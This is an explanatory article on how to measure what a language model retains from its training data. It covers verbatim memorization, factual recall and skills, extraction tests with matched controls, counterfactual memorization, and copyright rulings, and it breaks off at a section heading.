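# Verbatim memorization, factual recall and skill: what it means for a language model to have learned something from its training data

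## What can it mean to say that a model learned something from its training data?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Its developers adjust it to improve its predictions on a large collection of documents, called the training data. The model retains some of the content of those documents in some form, which matters for privacy, for copyright and for judging what the model could help a person do. Saying that a model learned something from a page of its training data can mean that it can recite the page, state a fact from it in new words, or carry out the task the page describes. A model may have one of these abilities without the others, so a test for one can miss the others completely.

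### How a model is trained and how it produces text

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this with the phrase "So long and thanks for", where the most likely next tokens are "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33 and "your" with 0.15.

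The model computes these probabilities using its weights, a fixed set of numbers. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Anything a model retains from its training data is in its weights, because it has no separate store of documents.

Training sets the model's weights. In pretraining, the first stage, the model is given text, mostly from the web, and predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The program then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Anything that improves prediction lowers the loss. To predict the end of "The square root of 4 is", a model can store that sentence or acquire some arithmetic,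 and the loss is the same if both methods give the correct token the same probability.

Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts, for instance to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but a prompt, the text that a user types in, does not. Jurafsky and Martin point out that whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends. Researchers therefore distinguish closed-book tests, in which the model answers from its weights alone, from open-book tests, in which the prompt contains the relevant text. Only a closed-book test provides evidence about what the model learned from training.

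Turning probabilities into text requires a rule for choosing tokens, and the rule affects what a test can detect. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "your" would follow "So long and thanks for" about 15 times in 100. Lowering a setting called temperature brings sampling closer to greedy decoding. In Jurafsky and Martin's worked example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

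The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

A passage's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks quickly with length. If a model assigns each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.5, the passage has a probability of about one in a quadrillion. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the passage has a probability of about 0.6. A long passage with a probability that high is either very predictable or one that the model has in some sense stored.

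### One web page and four things to take from it

Ilse Corrigan, an invented clock repairer, has a web page where she gives her name, her town, Port Ansley, and her phone number, 555-0142. She also describes how she repaired a mantel clock that had stopped. She let down the mainspring so that nothing would turn under force, then tried each wheel with a fingertip until she found one that would not move freely. "The oil on the third wheel had gone as thick as marmalade," she writes. She cleaned the ends of the axle and the holes they turn in, added a drop of fresh oil, and the clock ran. A developer later includes her page in a model's pretraining data.

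The model might learn the exact wording. In verbatim memorization, a model gives a specific training text a higher probability than the text's predictability can explain. We can test for this by giving the model Corrigan's page as far as "had gone as thick as" and looking at the probability of "marmalade". Most writers would have put "treacle", "honey" or "tar" there, so a model without her page in its training data should give "marmalade" a very low probability. *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter form of the test to whole documents by prompting the model with the first part and checking whether it produces the rest exactly.

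It might also depend on this one page. Suppose Corrigan's page ends with "Call today for a free estimate". The model will complete that line perfectly, and would have done so if she had never built a website, because thousands of other tradespeople wrote the same thing. Predicting the detail about her marmalade may depend much more on her page. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined counterfactual memorization as how much worse a model would predict a page if that page had been missing from the training data. If models trained with the page guess 80% of its tokens correctly, and models trained without it guess 50%, the score is 30 points. Questioning a single model cannot give that number, because the calculation also requires models trained without the page.

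A model may also learn where Ilse Corrigan works. Factual recall means correctly giving a fact that isn't in the prompt, in answer to a question worded differently from any training text. A suitable question is "Where would I have to travel to get a clock mended by Ilse Corrigan?" If the tester instead types the opening of the training sentence about her and the model supplies the town, it may only be continuing a memorized string. Kirchenbauer and colleagues separate factual from verbatim memorization in much the same way, and report that models very often learn facts without storing the documents word for word. Their test events, like Corrigan, were invented so that a model could not have met the answers in its earlier training.

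Last, the model might become able to work out how to repair a clock that Corrigan never mentions. A skill is a procedure that the model can apply to cases whose answers were not in the training data. The tester could describe a stopped cuckoo clock driven by hanging iron cones and ask what to do. This clock has no mainspring to let down, so Corrigan's instructions would fail at the first step if the model repeated them as written. A model with the skill would tell the owner to unhook the cones, which drive the clock in place of a spring, and then test the wheels one by one.

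If the model diagnosed the cuckoo clock correctly, that would show that it has the skill, but not that it learned it from Corrigan's page, because the web has many other accounts of clock repair. To test whether her page made the difference, someone would have to train models with and without it and compare how well they diagnose cuckoo clocks.

### Where the division comes from

Three of the four senses follow a taxonomy in *SoK*, a survey by Hartmann, Suri and colleagues (2023) of what language models memorize. *SoK* distinguishes verbatim text, facts, and ideas and algorithms, and adds writing styles, statistical properties of the training data, and the goals that developers instil in later training. It also says that a model can hold an algorithm as a description, as it might hold the plot of a novel, or as a behaviour, which means it can carry the algorithm out. This difference matters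 for any test of skill. A model that lists Corrigan's steps in the right order has the description, but only the cuckoo clock shows whether it has the behaviour.

Hartmann and colleagues treat dependence on one document, measured by comparing models trained with and without it, as one way to define memorization of text rather than as a separate category in that taxonomy. They suggest that the same comparison could work for facts, by removing every statement of a fact from the training data and checking whether the model still gives it.

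Zhang and colleagues based the comparison on a distinction from psychology between episodic memory, which holds the contents of individual events, and semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as grammar and facts. They cite the psychologists Endel Tulving for episodic memory and Larry Squire for semantic memory. They wanted language models to acquire semantic memory and avoid episodic memory, and they designed counterfactual memorization to measure the episodic kind. For a person, this is roughly the difference between remembering an afternoon spent reading Corrigan's page and knowing that old oil thickens.

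The analogy is useful, but it links the kind of content a model has to the number of documents that content came from, and the two can vary independently. Corrigan's town is a plain fact, which puts it on the semantic side, but only a single page supplied it. A model that has this fact depends on that page as heavily as it would for the marmalade. This is a good reason to distinguish factual recall from dependence on one document, and to test for each.

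None of this depends on a sharp line between memorizing and generalizing. Hartmann and colleagues define memorization only roughly, as learning that involves little generalization, and state that there is "no clear demarcation" between the two. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the distinction among the field's open questions. The line is hard to draw because a task such as recalling where Corrigan works involves both. The model must have retained an arbitrary detail that general understanding could not supply, and it must connect that detail with a question whose wording is new to it. The mixture varies by task. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), factual question answering shows the strongest memorization effect, while translation and reasoning rely more on generalization.

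One network can also memorize and generalize at once. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained image generators on sets of increasing size. The generators mostly reproduced their training images when the set was small and mostly made new ones when it was large. Over a range of sizes in between, the same generator did some of each. Larger networks continued to reproduce their training images up to larger set sizes. The result does not show at what size a language model would shift from one to the other, but it is evidence against treating memorization and generalization as mutually exclusive.

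### What the weights hold and what a prompt brings out

These tests measure what a model does, but the question is usually about what it contains. Hartmann and colleagues set aside the obvious definition, that a model has memorized whatever its weights store, because applying it would require working out everything the model has learned. Researchers instead measure what they can extract. The resulting figures are underestimates, since a better method might extract more.

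The decoding rule alone can hide a stored text. Suppose a training page contains "had gone as thick as marmalade", and after "had gone as thick as" the model gives treacle a probability of 0.45 and marmalade 0.40. Greedy decoding produces treacle every time, so the page appears to have left no trace. Yet 0.40 is far higher than marmalade's plausibility as a continuation would explain, and a tester who sampled five continuations would see it at least once about 92% of the time. Xiong and colleagues review experiments in which sampling revealed much more memorized text than greedy decoding, in one case nearly twice as much. Fine-tuning can also hide stored text. An assistant trained to protect privacy may decline to give a phone number that is still stored in its weights.

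Facts behave in a similar way. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models closed-book questions. When a model answered wrongly, they gave it the first token of the right answer and let it continue. For answers of more than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. In Corrigan's case, the tester would supply "Port" and see whether "Ansley" follows. The cue gives away part of the answer, so some of the corrections may just be better guesses. To test this, Sok and colleagues also gave the models wrong first tokens of the same answer type that had been just as probable beforehand. The models continued more confidently from the correct tokens than from the wrong ones, which is hard to explain if they had stored nothing about the answer.

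More attempts do not always produce the right answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from three open models and trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal calculations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong one when it was added to the list. Recognizing a supplied answer is easier than producing it, so this is evidence that the model stored the information, not that it can use it.

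*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on current models. It tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as encoded if the model could supply it when given the original passage up to that point. It counted as known only if the model also answered four separately worded questions, two of which asked about the fact in reverse. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them when they had to answer immediately. When models could reason in writing first, they recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not give directly.

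Developers are likely to favour Wikipedia in training, so we shouldn't expect a model to encode 95% of the facts on clock repairers' websites. But a model can encode a fact and still fail to recall it, so one failed question is weak evidence that the fact is absent. If a model fails to name the town where Corrigan works, the tester has learned that this prompt, with this decoding rule, did not produce the answer. The evidence for absence gets stronger if other wordings, repeated sampling and prompting with the original passage also fail.

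Hartmann and colleagues note that a correct answer may come from memory, from reasoning over other facts, or from a plausible invention that happens to be true. For example, if another page mentioned that Corrigan rents the shop beside Port Ansley's post office, the model could work out her town from that. But it could not work out her phone number by reasoning, and a blind guess at the last four digits alone would be right one time in 10,000.

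## When does reproducing a text show that the model memorized it?

Reproducing a training text is evidence of memorization only if the model would have been unlikely to produce the same words without having seen them. A model that correctly gives Ilse Corrigan's phone number has almost certainly stored it, because the chance of guessing it is tiny and easy to calculate. Nobody can calculate that chance for ordinary prose, and researchers disagree mostly about how to estimate it.

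### The prefix and suffix test

The standard test uses a passage known to be in the training data. The tester splits it into a prefix and a suffix, usually of 50 tokens each, and prompts the model with only the prefix. The model continues the text under greedy decoding. If every token of the continuation matches the suffix, the passage counts as extracted, which means that prompting has made the model output a memorized text. Repeating the test over thousands of passages gives an extraction rate, which some developers publish when they release a model.

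The suffix has to be long because a capable model can finish many short phrases it has never seen. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives 50 tokens, about 37 words, as the shortest match the field accepts as evidence of memorization.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or no. A finer measure is the probability of the whole suffix given the prefix. This is the product of the probabilities of the suffix tokens, each conditioned on the prefix and the suffix tokens before it. The tester can compute this without sampling, by feeding in the prefix with its true suffix and reading off the probability the model gives each suffix token.

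The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix every time, but the probability of the whole suffix is only about 0.005, so sampling would produce it about once in 200 attempts. A suffix can also fail the greedy test because one token ranked second, as "marmalade" did behind "treacle", even if the model gave the whole suffix a high probability.

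Neither measure is good evidence of memorization if the prompt supplies the answer. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show this with an extreme case in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*. They gave an assistant version of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, the openings of 3,000 Wikipedia entries from its training data and told it to repeat them word for word. It repeated 70.1% of them exactly, and 70.6% of another 3,000 openings written after its training data ended. A tester who had tried only the first set might have mistaken this copying for memorization.

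A less obvious version of the same mistake appears in a published method for detecting memorization. The method searches for strange-looking prompts that make a model produce a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper and colleagues relaxed the success condition slightly and made the method work on Llama 2 13B for a famous line by Wayne Gretzky. It worked equally well for a remark Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained. Llama 2 may still have memorized Gretzky's line, but success with this method is no evidence that it did.

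### Comparing with texts the model never saw

In both cases the tester found the mistake by running the same procedure on texts the model could not have memorized. Cooper and colleagues turn this check into a formal test. They use matched controls, which are texts with the same source, format and length as the text under test, but which were not in the training data. If the text under test was not in the training data either, its score should look like another control score.

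The tester first chooses a false-positive rate, which is how often the test may wrongly call an unseen text memorized. Suppose that rate is 0.1% and there are 5,000 controls. The tester computes the suffix probability of every control, ranks them, and takes the fifth-highest as the threshold. Any text with a higher probability than that counts as memorized. The general rule for *N* controls and a false-positive rate α is to use the *K*-th highest control score, where *K* is α(*N* + 1) rounded down. An equivalent rule is to calculate

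p = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high as the text) / (N + 1)

and claim memorization when *p* is no greater than α.

Statisticians call this a conformal test. It works because an unseen text, chosen in the same way as the controls, is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 5,001 scores. Its chance of landing in the top five is 5 in 5,001, or just under 0.1%, however the probabilities are distributed. With 5,000 controls, a tester can't set the false-positive rate below 1 in 5,001.

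As with other failed tests, a text that falls below the threshold may still be memorized, so the test supports no conclusion about it.

### What the controls changed for Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues applied the comparison to the base version of OLMo 2 32B, which was not trained as an assistant. Its training data is public, so they could check what the model was trained on. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Every prompt was a 50-token prefix, and they tested suffixes of 10 and 50 tokens, first with greedy decoding.

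| Suffix length | Training texts reproduced exactly | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

Running the same test on control texts that the model cannot have memorized shows how often it matches a text by prediction alone. With 10-token suffixes, the model matched controls about a quarter as often as training texts, so an experiment without controls would have overstated memorization substantially. The problem is worse with shorter suffixes. With one-token suffixes, the model matched 65% of the training texts and 58% of the controls. The comparison doesn't identify which of the reproduced texts the model predicted without having memorized them.

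At 50 tokens the floor almost disappears. The model reproduced only one control, and that control turned out to contain text from before the cutoff, so the true share of false positives is probably below 5%.

Using suffix probabilities instead of greedy decoding changes the results. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, because the model was nearly certain of some endings it had never seen. A 50-token suffix needed a probability above only 0.0000089, or about one in 112,000, because the model gave almost no unseen suffix of that length a higher probability. After subtracting the false-positive rate, Cooper and colleagues found that 1.06% of the training texts were memorized according to the 10-token test and 2.64% according to the 50-token test. The longer suffix gave evidence of memorization for more than twice as many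 texts, although it had produced only a tenth as many exact matches under greedy decoding.

This method also allows a fair comparison between models of different sizes. A larger model predicts all text better, so a higher extraction rate alone would not show that it had memorized more. But it also predicts the controls better, which raises its threshold. In a version of the experiment with a 1% false-positive rate, the share of 50-token suffixes that counted as memorized still rose from 7.62% for the OLMo 2 model with 7 billion weights to 11.38% for the one with 32 billion.

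This test depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the texts under test, the threshold will be too low and the tester will overstate memorization. If some of them were in the training data, the threshold will be too high. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of their 5,000 controls had this second problem, because new Wikipedia entries reuse old text. Removing those 12 raised the measured rate at the strictest setting from 0.44% to 3.06%.

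### A result without controls

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that leading models fine-tuned on one author's books could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book outside the fine-tuning set. People considering copyright lawsuits asked Cooper about the paper, and Cooper explained how the figure arises.

The researchers cut the book into excerpts of roughly 300 to 500 words. They had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt at about half its length, then asked the fine-tuned model to write the passage from the summary 100 times. They counted any run of five words in an output as reproduced if it appeared anywhere in the book. A book with 300 excerpts would give 30,000 outputs, or about 100 times as much text as the book. Cooper gives the invented example of a match on "two cups on the table", which many novelists could have written.

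The summaries may also have supplied some of the words. The researchers discounted five-word runs that appeared in the prompt, but a model could rebuild a phrase from words scattered through the summary. They did not run the procedure on books outside the models' training data, so nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is due to memorization.

Cooper objects to using counts of short matches to measure how much text a model has memorized. But Cooper accepts the paper's longest matches, which for some books run to hundreds of consecutive words, as real extraction. Cooper also thinks it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal large amounts of memorized text in leading models.

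### Texts that survive their own removal

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) questioned whether even long exact matches show memorization. To test this, they trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They then prompted each model with the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the documents for which it produced the next 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights did so for 151,598 documents. They deleted all of those passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

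A model trained on data from which only exact copies of each 50-token passage had been deleted still completed up to about 40% of the passages. A much stricter filter removed any stretch of training text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage on the list, and a model trained on the remaining text still completed about 1%.

Cooper and colleagues reply that the 40% doesn't undermine extraction as evidence of memorization, because Liu and colleagues had not removed near-duplicates. A model trained on a copy of a passage with different spacing or a changed word has, for practical purposes, been trained on the passage itself. Cooper and colleagues therefore count a text as part of the training data if any training text is within a set number of edits of it. By that definition, many of the "removed" passages were still in the training data.

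Liu and colleagues' findings support this reply. They searched the training data for near-duplicates of a random sample of the surviving passages and found them for every one. The stricter filter mostly left passages that follow a pattern, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model can continue those without having stored them, but the test would not count them as memorized, because the model could continue similar unseen patterns just as easily and matched controls would also score high. The main experiment also used 25-token suffixes, half the length that Cooper gives as the accepted minimum.

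Liu and colleagues' second experiment is harder to reconcile with a definition of memorization that allows only a few edits. The texts, which included a Google blog post and a social media post, were too recent for the models to have seen. The researchers made up to 2,000 damaged copies of each text and fine-tuned small open models on them. In one version of the experiment, they replaced about half the tokens with random ones. Even a model with half a billion weights could then complete the original text exactly, though its training data had contained no intact copy. The definition would class that text as unseen, yet the model plainly got it from the fine-tuning data.

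That experiment required someone who already had the text and set out to hide it, so it isn't evidence that models often assemble long passages from unrelated sources. But it does limit what we can conclude from a match. If a model completes 50 tokens of Corrigan's page, we can conclude that it was trained on those words or something very close to them, but not that they came from her website, since a business directory might have copied the page with slightly different punctuation.

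### Recited, reconstructed, recalled or guessed

Near-duplicates and patterns suggest that exact completions have different causes. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied texts for which a Pythia model, one of a family of open models with public training data, was given 32 tokens and produced the next 32 exactly. They called a completion recited if the training data contained at least six duplicates, as it often does for software licences and passages of scripture. They called it reconstructed if the text followed a simple template, either repeating a short phrase or counting upwards. They called the rest, which the model had seen only a few times, recollected.

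Recited texts were the majority in models of every size. The recollected share grew from 4.49% in the smallest model (70 million weights) to 11.34% in the largest (12 billion). Reconstruction barely increased, which suggests that even the smallest models could continue simple templates.

Of these groups, the recollected texts are the most worrying for someone like Corrigan, whose page appears once. In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) doubt that these texts form a separate kind. They examined the Pythia models' attention weights, which set how much a model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They then trained a second network to sort texts into Prashanth and colleagues' categories from those weights alone. It often failed, most of all on the recollected texts, and its lowest score on any category was 64.7 out of 100.

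A simpler division worked much better, with a lowest score of 89.0. It separates texts that the model did not memorize, texts that it guessed, and texts that it recalled. A text counts as guessed if roughly half or more of the suffix can be inferred from the prefix. Sorting is easier with fewer categories, but the simpler division still scored well above the best four-way division after Dentan and colleagues adjusted for this difference.

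They conclude that memorization from a few exposures may be an illusion, and they cite earlier work in which most apparent cases turned out to have near-duplicates or follow templates that the sorting rules had missed. The near-duplicates are better evidence than the attention weights, which show only that a model handles rare and common memorized texts in similar ways. That could be true even if the model had stored some texts after seeing them twice.

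Both studies treat some exact completions as predictions rather than memories. The definition of verbatim memorization used here excludes guessed and reconstructed texts, because their predictability explains their high probability. It includes recited texts, even though the model may have learned them from hundreds of pages. A model that supplied Corrigan's "marmalade" would be recalling the word rather than guessing it.

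### How much of a book can a model hold?

An author usually wants to know whether a model memorized a particular book, which rates for a large collection such as Wikipedia don't show. Cooper and colleagues tested the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on four books from Books3, a collection that Meta included in the model's training data. They slid a window along each book and computed the probability that the model would produce each 50-token suffix after the 50 tokens before it. The windows overlapped, so every stretch of text appeared in many suffixes.

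As a control, the researchers used a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training data ended. They first removed any quotations of older material from it. Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*, for example, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had almost certainly seen. They then took the highest probability that the model gave to any remaining passage, rounded it up to a power of ten, and used the result as the threshold for the older book.

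| Book tested | Control | Threshold | Share of book above threshold | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | almost none | almost none |

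Even a probability of 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorization, because over 50 tokens it amounts to an average of about 0.38 per token. No passage in the new prose of *The Secret of Secrets* had a higher probability than that, while more than two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* did. The last row of the table shows that a book can be in the training data without being memorized to any measurable extent.

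These percentages have a weaker guarantee than the Wikipedia results because each threshold is the highest score in a single book, with no false-positive rate, and a newer novel may be inherently easier or harder to predict than an older one. Most of the memorized text in the first three books scored at least 100,000 times the threshold, so a modest difference in predictability would not change the overall result. For some works, no close match can exist. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a tester would have to use other mysteries the model has not seen and qualify the claim.

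### Memorized text that nobody could extract

If a model gives a suffix probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that the suffix appears at least once in *n* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a user to have a 95% chance of at least one success, this probability must be 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p* when *p* is small.

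For *p* = 0.001, that comes to 2,995 attempts, which a computer program can easily make. For *p* = 10⁻²¹, it comes to about 3 × 10²¹, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand attempts per second. Both suffixes could count as memorized, but someone trying to read the book for free could extract only the first in practice.

Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison with controls and that a user could also obtain within a realistic number of attempts. In their example of 100,000 attempts, a suffix needs a probability of at least 0.00003 to have a 95% chance of being generated. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets that threshold, although 68.5% is memorized. Including near-verbatim copies, with up to five token edits, raises the extractable share to 18.7%.

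Beam search, an alternative to random sampling, follows many promising continuations at the same time and keeps the best ones. Using about as much compute as 20 samples, it recovered 10.4% of the book verbatim. This included 1.8% of the book that random sampling would have been unlikely to produce in 100,000 attempts. The extractable share therefore depends on the method as well as the budget, and a better method could raise it.

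In these experiments, the tester supplied 50 tokens of the real book before every suffix, which a reader without a copy could not do. Supplying the real text each time was unnecessary for at least one book. Cooper describes one continuous run in which Llama 3.1 70B produced the whole of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, more than 300 pages, nearly verbatim.

The same arithmetic can be used to check whether a model reproduced a novel by luck, a common objection to treating extraction as evidence. A model could in principle produce almost any string, just as a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually type Shakespeare, so what matters is how many attempts the model needs. For *The Da Vinci Code*, text that a user could extract within 100,000 attempts has a probability at least ten quadrillion times higher than the highest probability the model gave to unseen prose by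 the same author.

### Does the model itself contain a copy?

*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two court rulings from November 2025 that gave opposite answers to that question. A regional court in Munich found that ChatGPT contained a copy of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs, while the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion, an image generator, was not itself an infringing copy of Getty Images' pictures. Both were first-instance rulings, and they concerned different kinds of model. The Munich court took the same position in July 2026 in a case against the music generator Suno. It held that the model copies the songs because people can extract the originals from it, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026). American courts have not yet decided the point. Lemley and Cooper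 think that under current law they will probably find a copy only where extracting the work is straightforward, an outcome the two consider unsatisfying as policy. (Lemley has represented AI developers in some of the American cases.) On that approach, the 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* that a user could extract would matter more than the 68.5% that the model has memorized.

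## How much does one document change what the model can do?

If Meta had left its copy of *The Da Vinci Code* out of Llama's training data, the model might still have learned passages from the book, because web pages quote it. An extraction test therefore can't show how much any one document contributed. Counterfactual memorization measures that contribution by comparing models trained with and without the document.

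### One set of models for every document

Zhang and colleagues define the counterfactual memorization of a document *x* as

mem(x) = E[M(A(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(A(S), x) | x not in S]

Here *S* is a random subset of the training documents, *A*(*S*) is a model trained on that subset, and *M* measures how well the model predicts *x*. Zhang and colleagues measured this as the share of tokens in *x* that the model predicts correctly when given all the tokens before each one. *E* is the average over many subsets and over the randomness in training.

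Zhang and colleagues trained many models, each on its own random subset of the data. Every page is in some subsets and missing from others, so a tester can sort the same models into two groups for any page and compare the groups' averages. Comparing just two models, one trained with Corrigan's page and one without, would be less reliable. Training involves chance, so two models would differ somewhat even if their data were identical, and that noise could hide the effect of one page. The tester would also need a new pair of models for every other page. This table illustrates the group comparison with four models and invented results.

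| Model | Corrigan's page | Accuracy on it | A soup recipe | Accuracy on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in | 81% | in | 70% |
| 2 | in | 79% | out | 61% |
| 3 | out | 52% | in | 74% |
| 4 | out | 48% | out | 59% |

Corrigan's page scores 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. The recipe scores 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, with no further training. Real estimates need many more models. When Zhang and colleagues ranked documents using separate groups of models, the rankings agreed closely once each group had about 96 models.

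An extraction test doesn't measure how a model trained without the text would perform. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that the test implicitly assumes such a model would fail to complete the text. Matched controls check that assumption by testing the same model on similar texts that were not in its training data. Counterfactual memorization instead compares how models trained with and without the text perform on it.

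### Capital letters, news and stock options

In work first posted in 2021, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models on each of three datasets: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia entries. Each model had about 112 million weights and made 60 passes through a random 25% of about 2.1 million documents. For each dataset, about 100 models trained on any given document and about 300 did not. Some of the scores from the news dataset are shown below.

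| Text | Counterfactual memorization |
|---|---|
| A report printed entirely in capital letters | 0.65 |
| A recipe with a list of ingredients | 0.58 |
| A news report about a suspended school student | 0.28 |
| Two notices about stock options that follow the same template | 0.036 each |

The models guessed 47.6% of the tokens correctly in news articles they had trained on and 31.1% in articles they had not, so an average article would score about 0.165, the difference between the two. The report in capitals scored far higher, probably because the models saw little similar text in other documents. The stock option notices differed mainly in the company, dates and prices, so a model that had never seen the notice about Abercrombie & Fitch could predict most of it after training on the one about Digital Realty and others like it.

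About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-duplicate. Among these, articles with more near-duplicates tended to have lower counterfactual memorization scores, with a correlation of −0.39. Extraction tests show the opposite pattern, with models most readily reproducing heavily duplicated texts. Prashanth and colleagues expect counterfactual memorization to be most common among the texts they call "recollected", which appear only a few times in the training data.

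### A page with 99 near-copies

If Corrigan's page is the only one of its kind, it scores 0.30, as in the example with four models.

Now suppose that 99 business directories have copied the page with small changes. If a model is trained on a random quarter of the documents, but not on the original, its training data still includes about 25 of the copies (99 × 0.25 = 24.75). With the original, the training data includes about 26 versions in all. If the model trained without the original predicts 97.0% of the page's tokens correctly and the model trained with it predicts 97.2%, the page scores 0.002, although both models can reproduce nearly all of it. The chance that a model trained without the original also missed every copy is 0.75⁹⁹, less than one in a trillion.

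Even a few copies lower the score. In a simplified case, seeing one version raises a model's accuracy from 50% to 80%, and further versions add nothing. If there are *k* copies elsewhere, a model trained without the original has a probability of 0.75ᵏ of also being trained without any of the copies, so the score is 0.30 × 0.75ᵏ. One copy reduces it from 0.30 to 0.225, five to 0.07, and ten to 0.017.

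A low score can therefore mean that the model memorized the text from many places. If Corrigan persuaded the developer to leave her page out of the next model's training data, that model would reproduce the page about as well as the old model does.

Retraining has shown the same thing with real text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment of deleting exact copies of passages, using a model with 1.5 billion weights trained on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the tested sequences exactly, though it had never seen an exact copy of them. Comparing models trained with and without the exact copies would give these sequences low scores, because both models could complete them.

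One remedy is to treat a page and its near-copies as a single document, as Cooper and colleagues do when they decide whether a text was in the training data. The tester would then put all 100 versions in a subset or leave them all out. To do this, the tester must first find the copies, because choosing individual pages at random would almost never exclude every one. Software can find pages with overlapping wording, but it could miss a page that gives Corrigan's phone number in a completely different sentence.

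The effect of a single document is even harder to measure for skills. A model may have learned clock repair from thousands of pages that share no wording. Removing any one of them might make no measurable difference, even if removing them all would leave the model unable to diagnose a stopped clock.

### Other reasons for a low score

A page can also score low because it is too hard to learn. Zhang and colleagues found low scores for the hardest texts, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, because even the models trained on them predicted them poorly. Texts of intermediate difficulty scored highest. If models trained with a page correctly predict 12% of its tokens and models trained without it predict 10%, the score is 0.02, the same as if the figures were 98% and 96%. The models have learned almost nothing of the page in the first case but can predict nearly all of it in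 the second, so a tester has to look at the two averages as well as the difference.

The method is also impractical for the models that most people use, because training a leading model hundreds of times would be too expensive. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their models and datasets were orders of magnitude smaller than those of GPT-3, which dates from 2020. They also made 60 passes through their training data, whereas developers often pass through a large pretraining dataset only once. The models began to overfit after about five passes, getting better at their training documents but worse at new ones. Scores rose with the number of passes, so the figures are weak evidence of how much a leading model depends on a typical page.

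Lesci and colleagues also object that averaging over hundreds of training runs shows how a type of model tends to respond to a page, not what one particular model learned from it. Corrigan presumably cares more about the model a company has released than about what would happen on average if the company retrained it.

### Cheaper estimates

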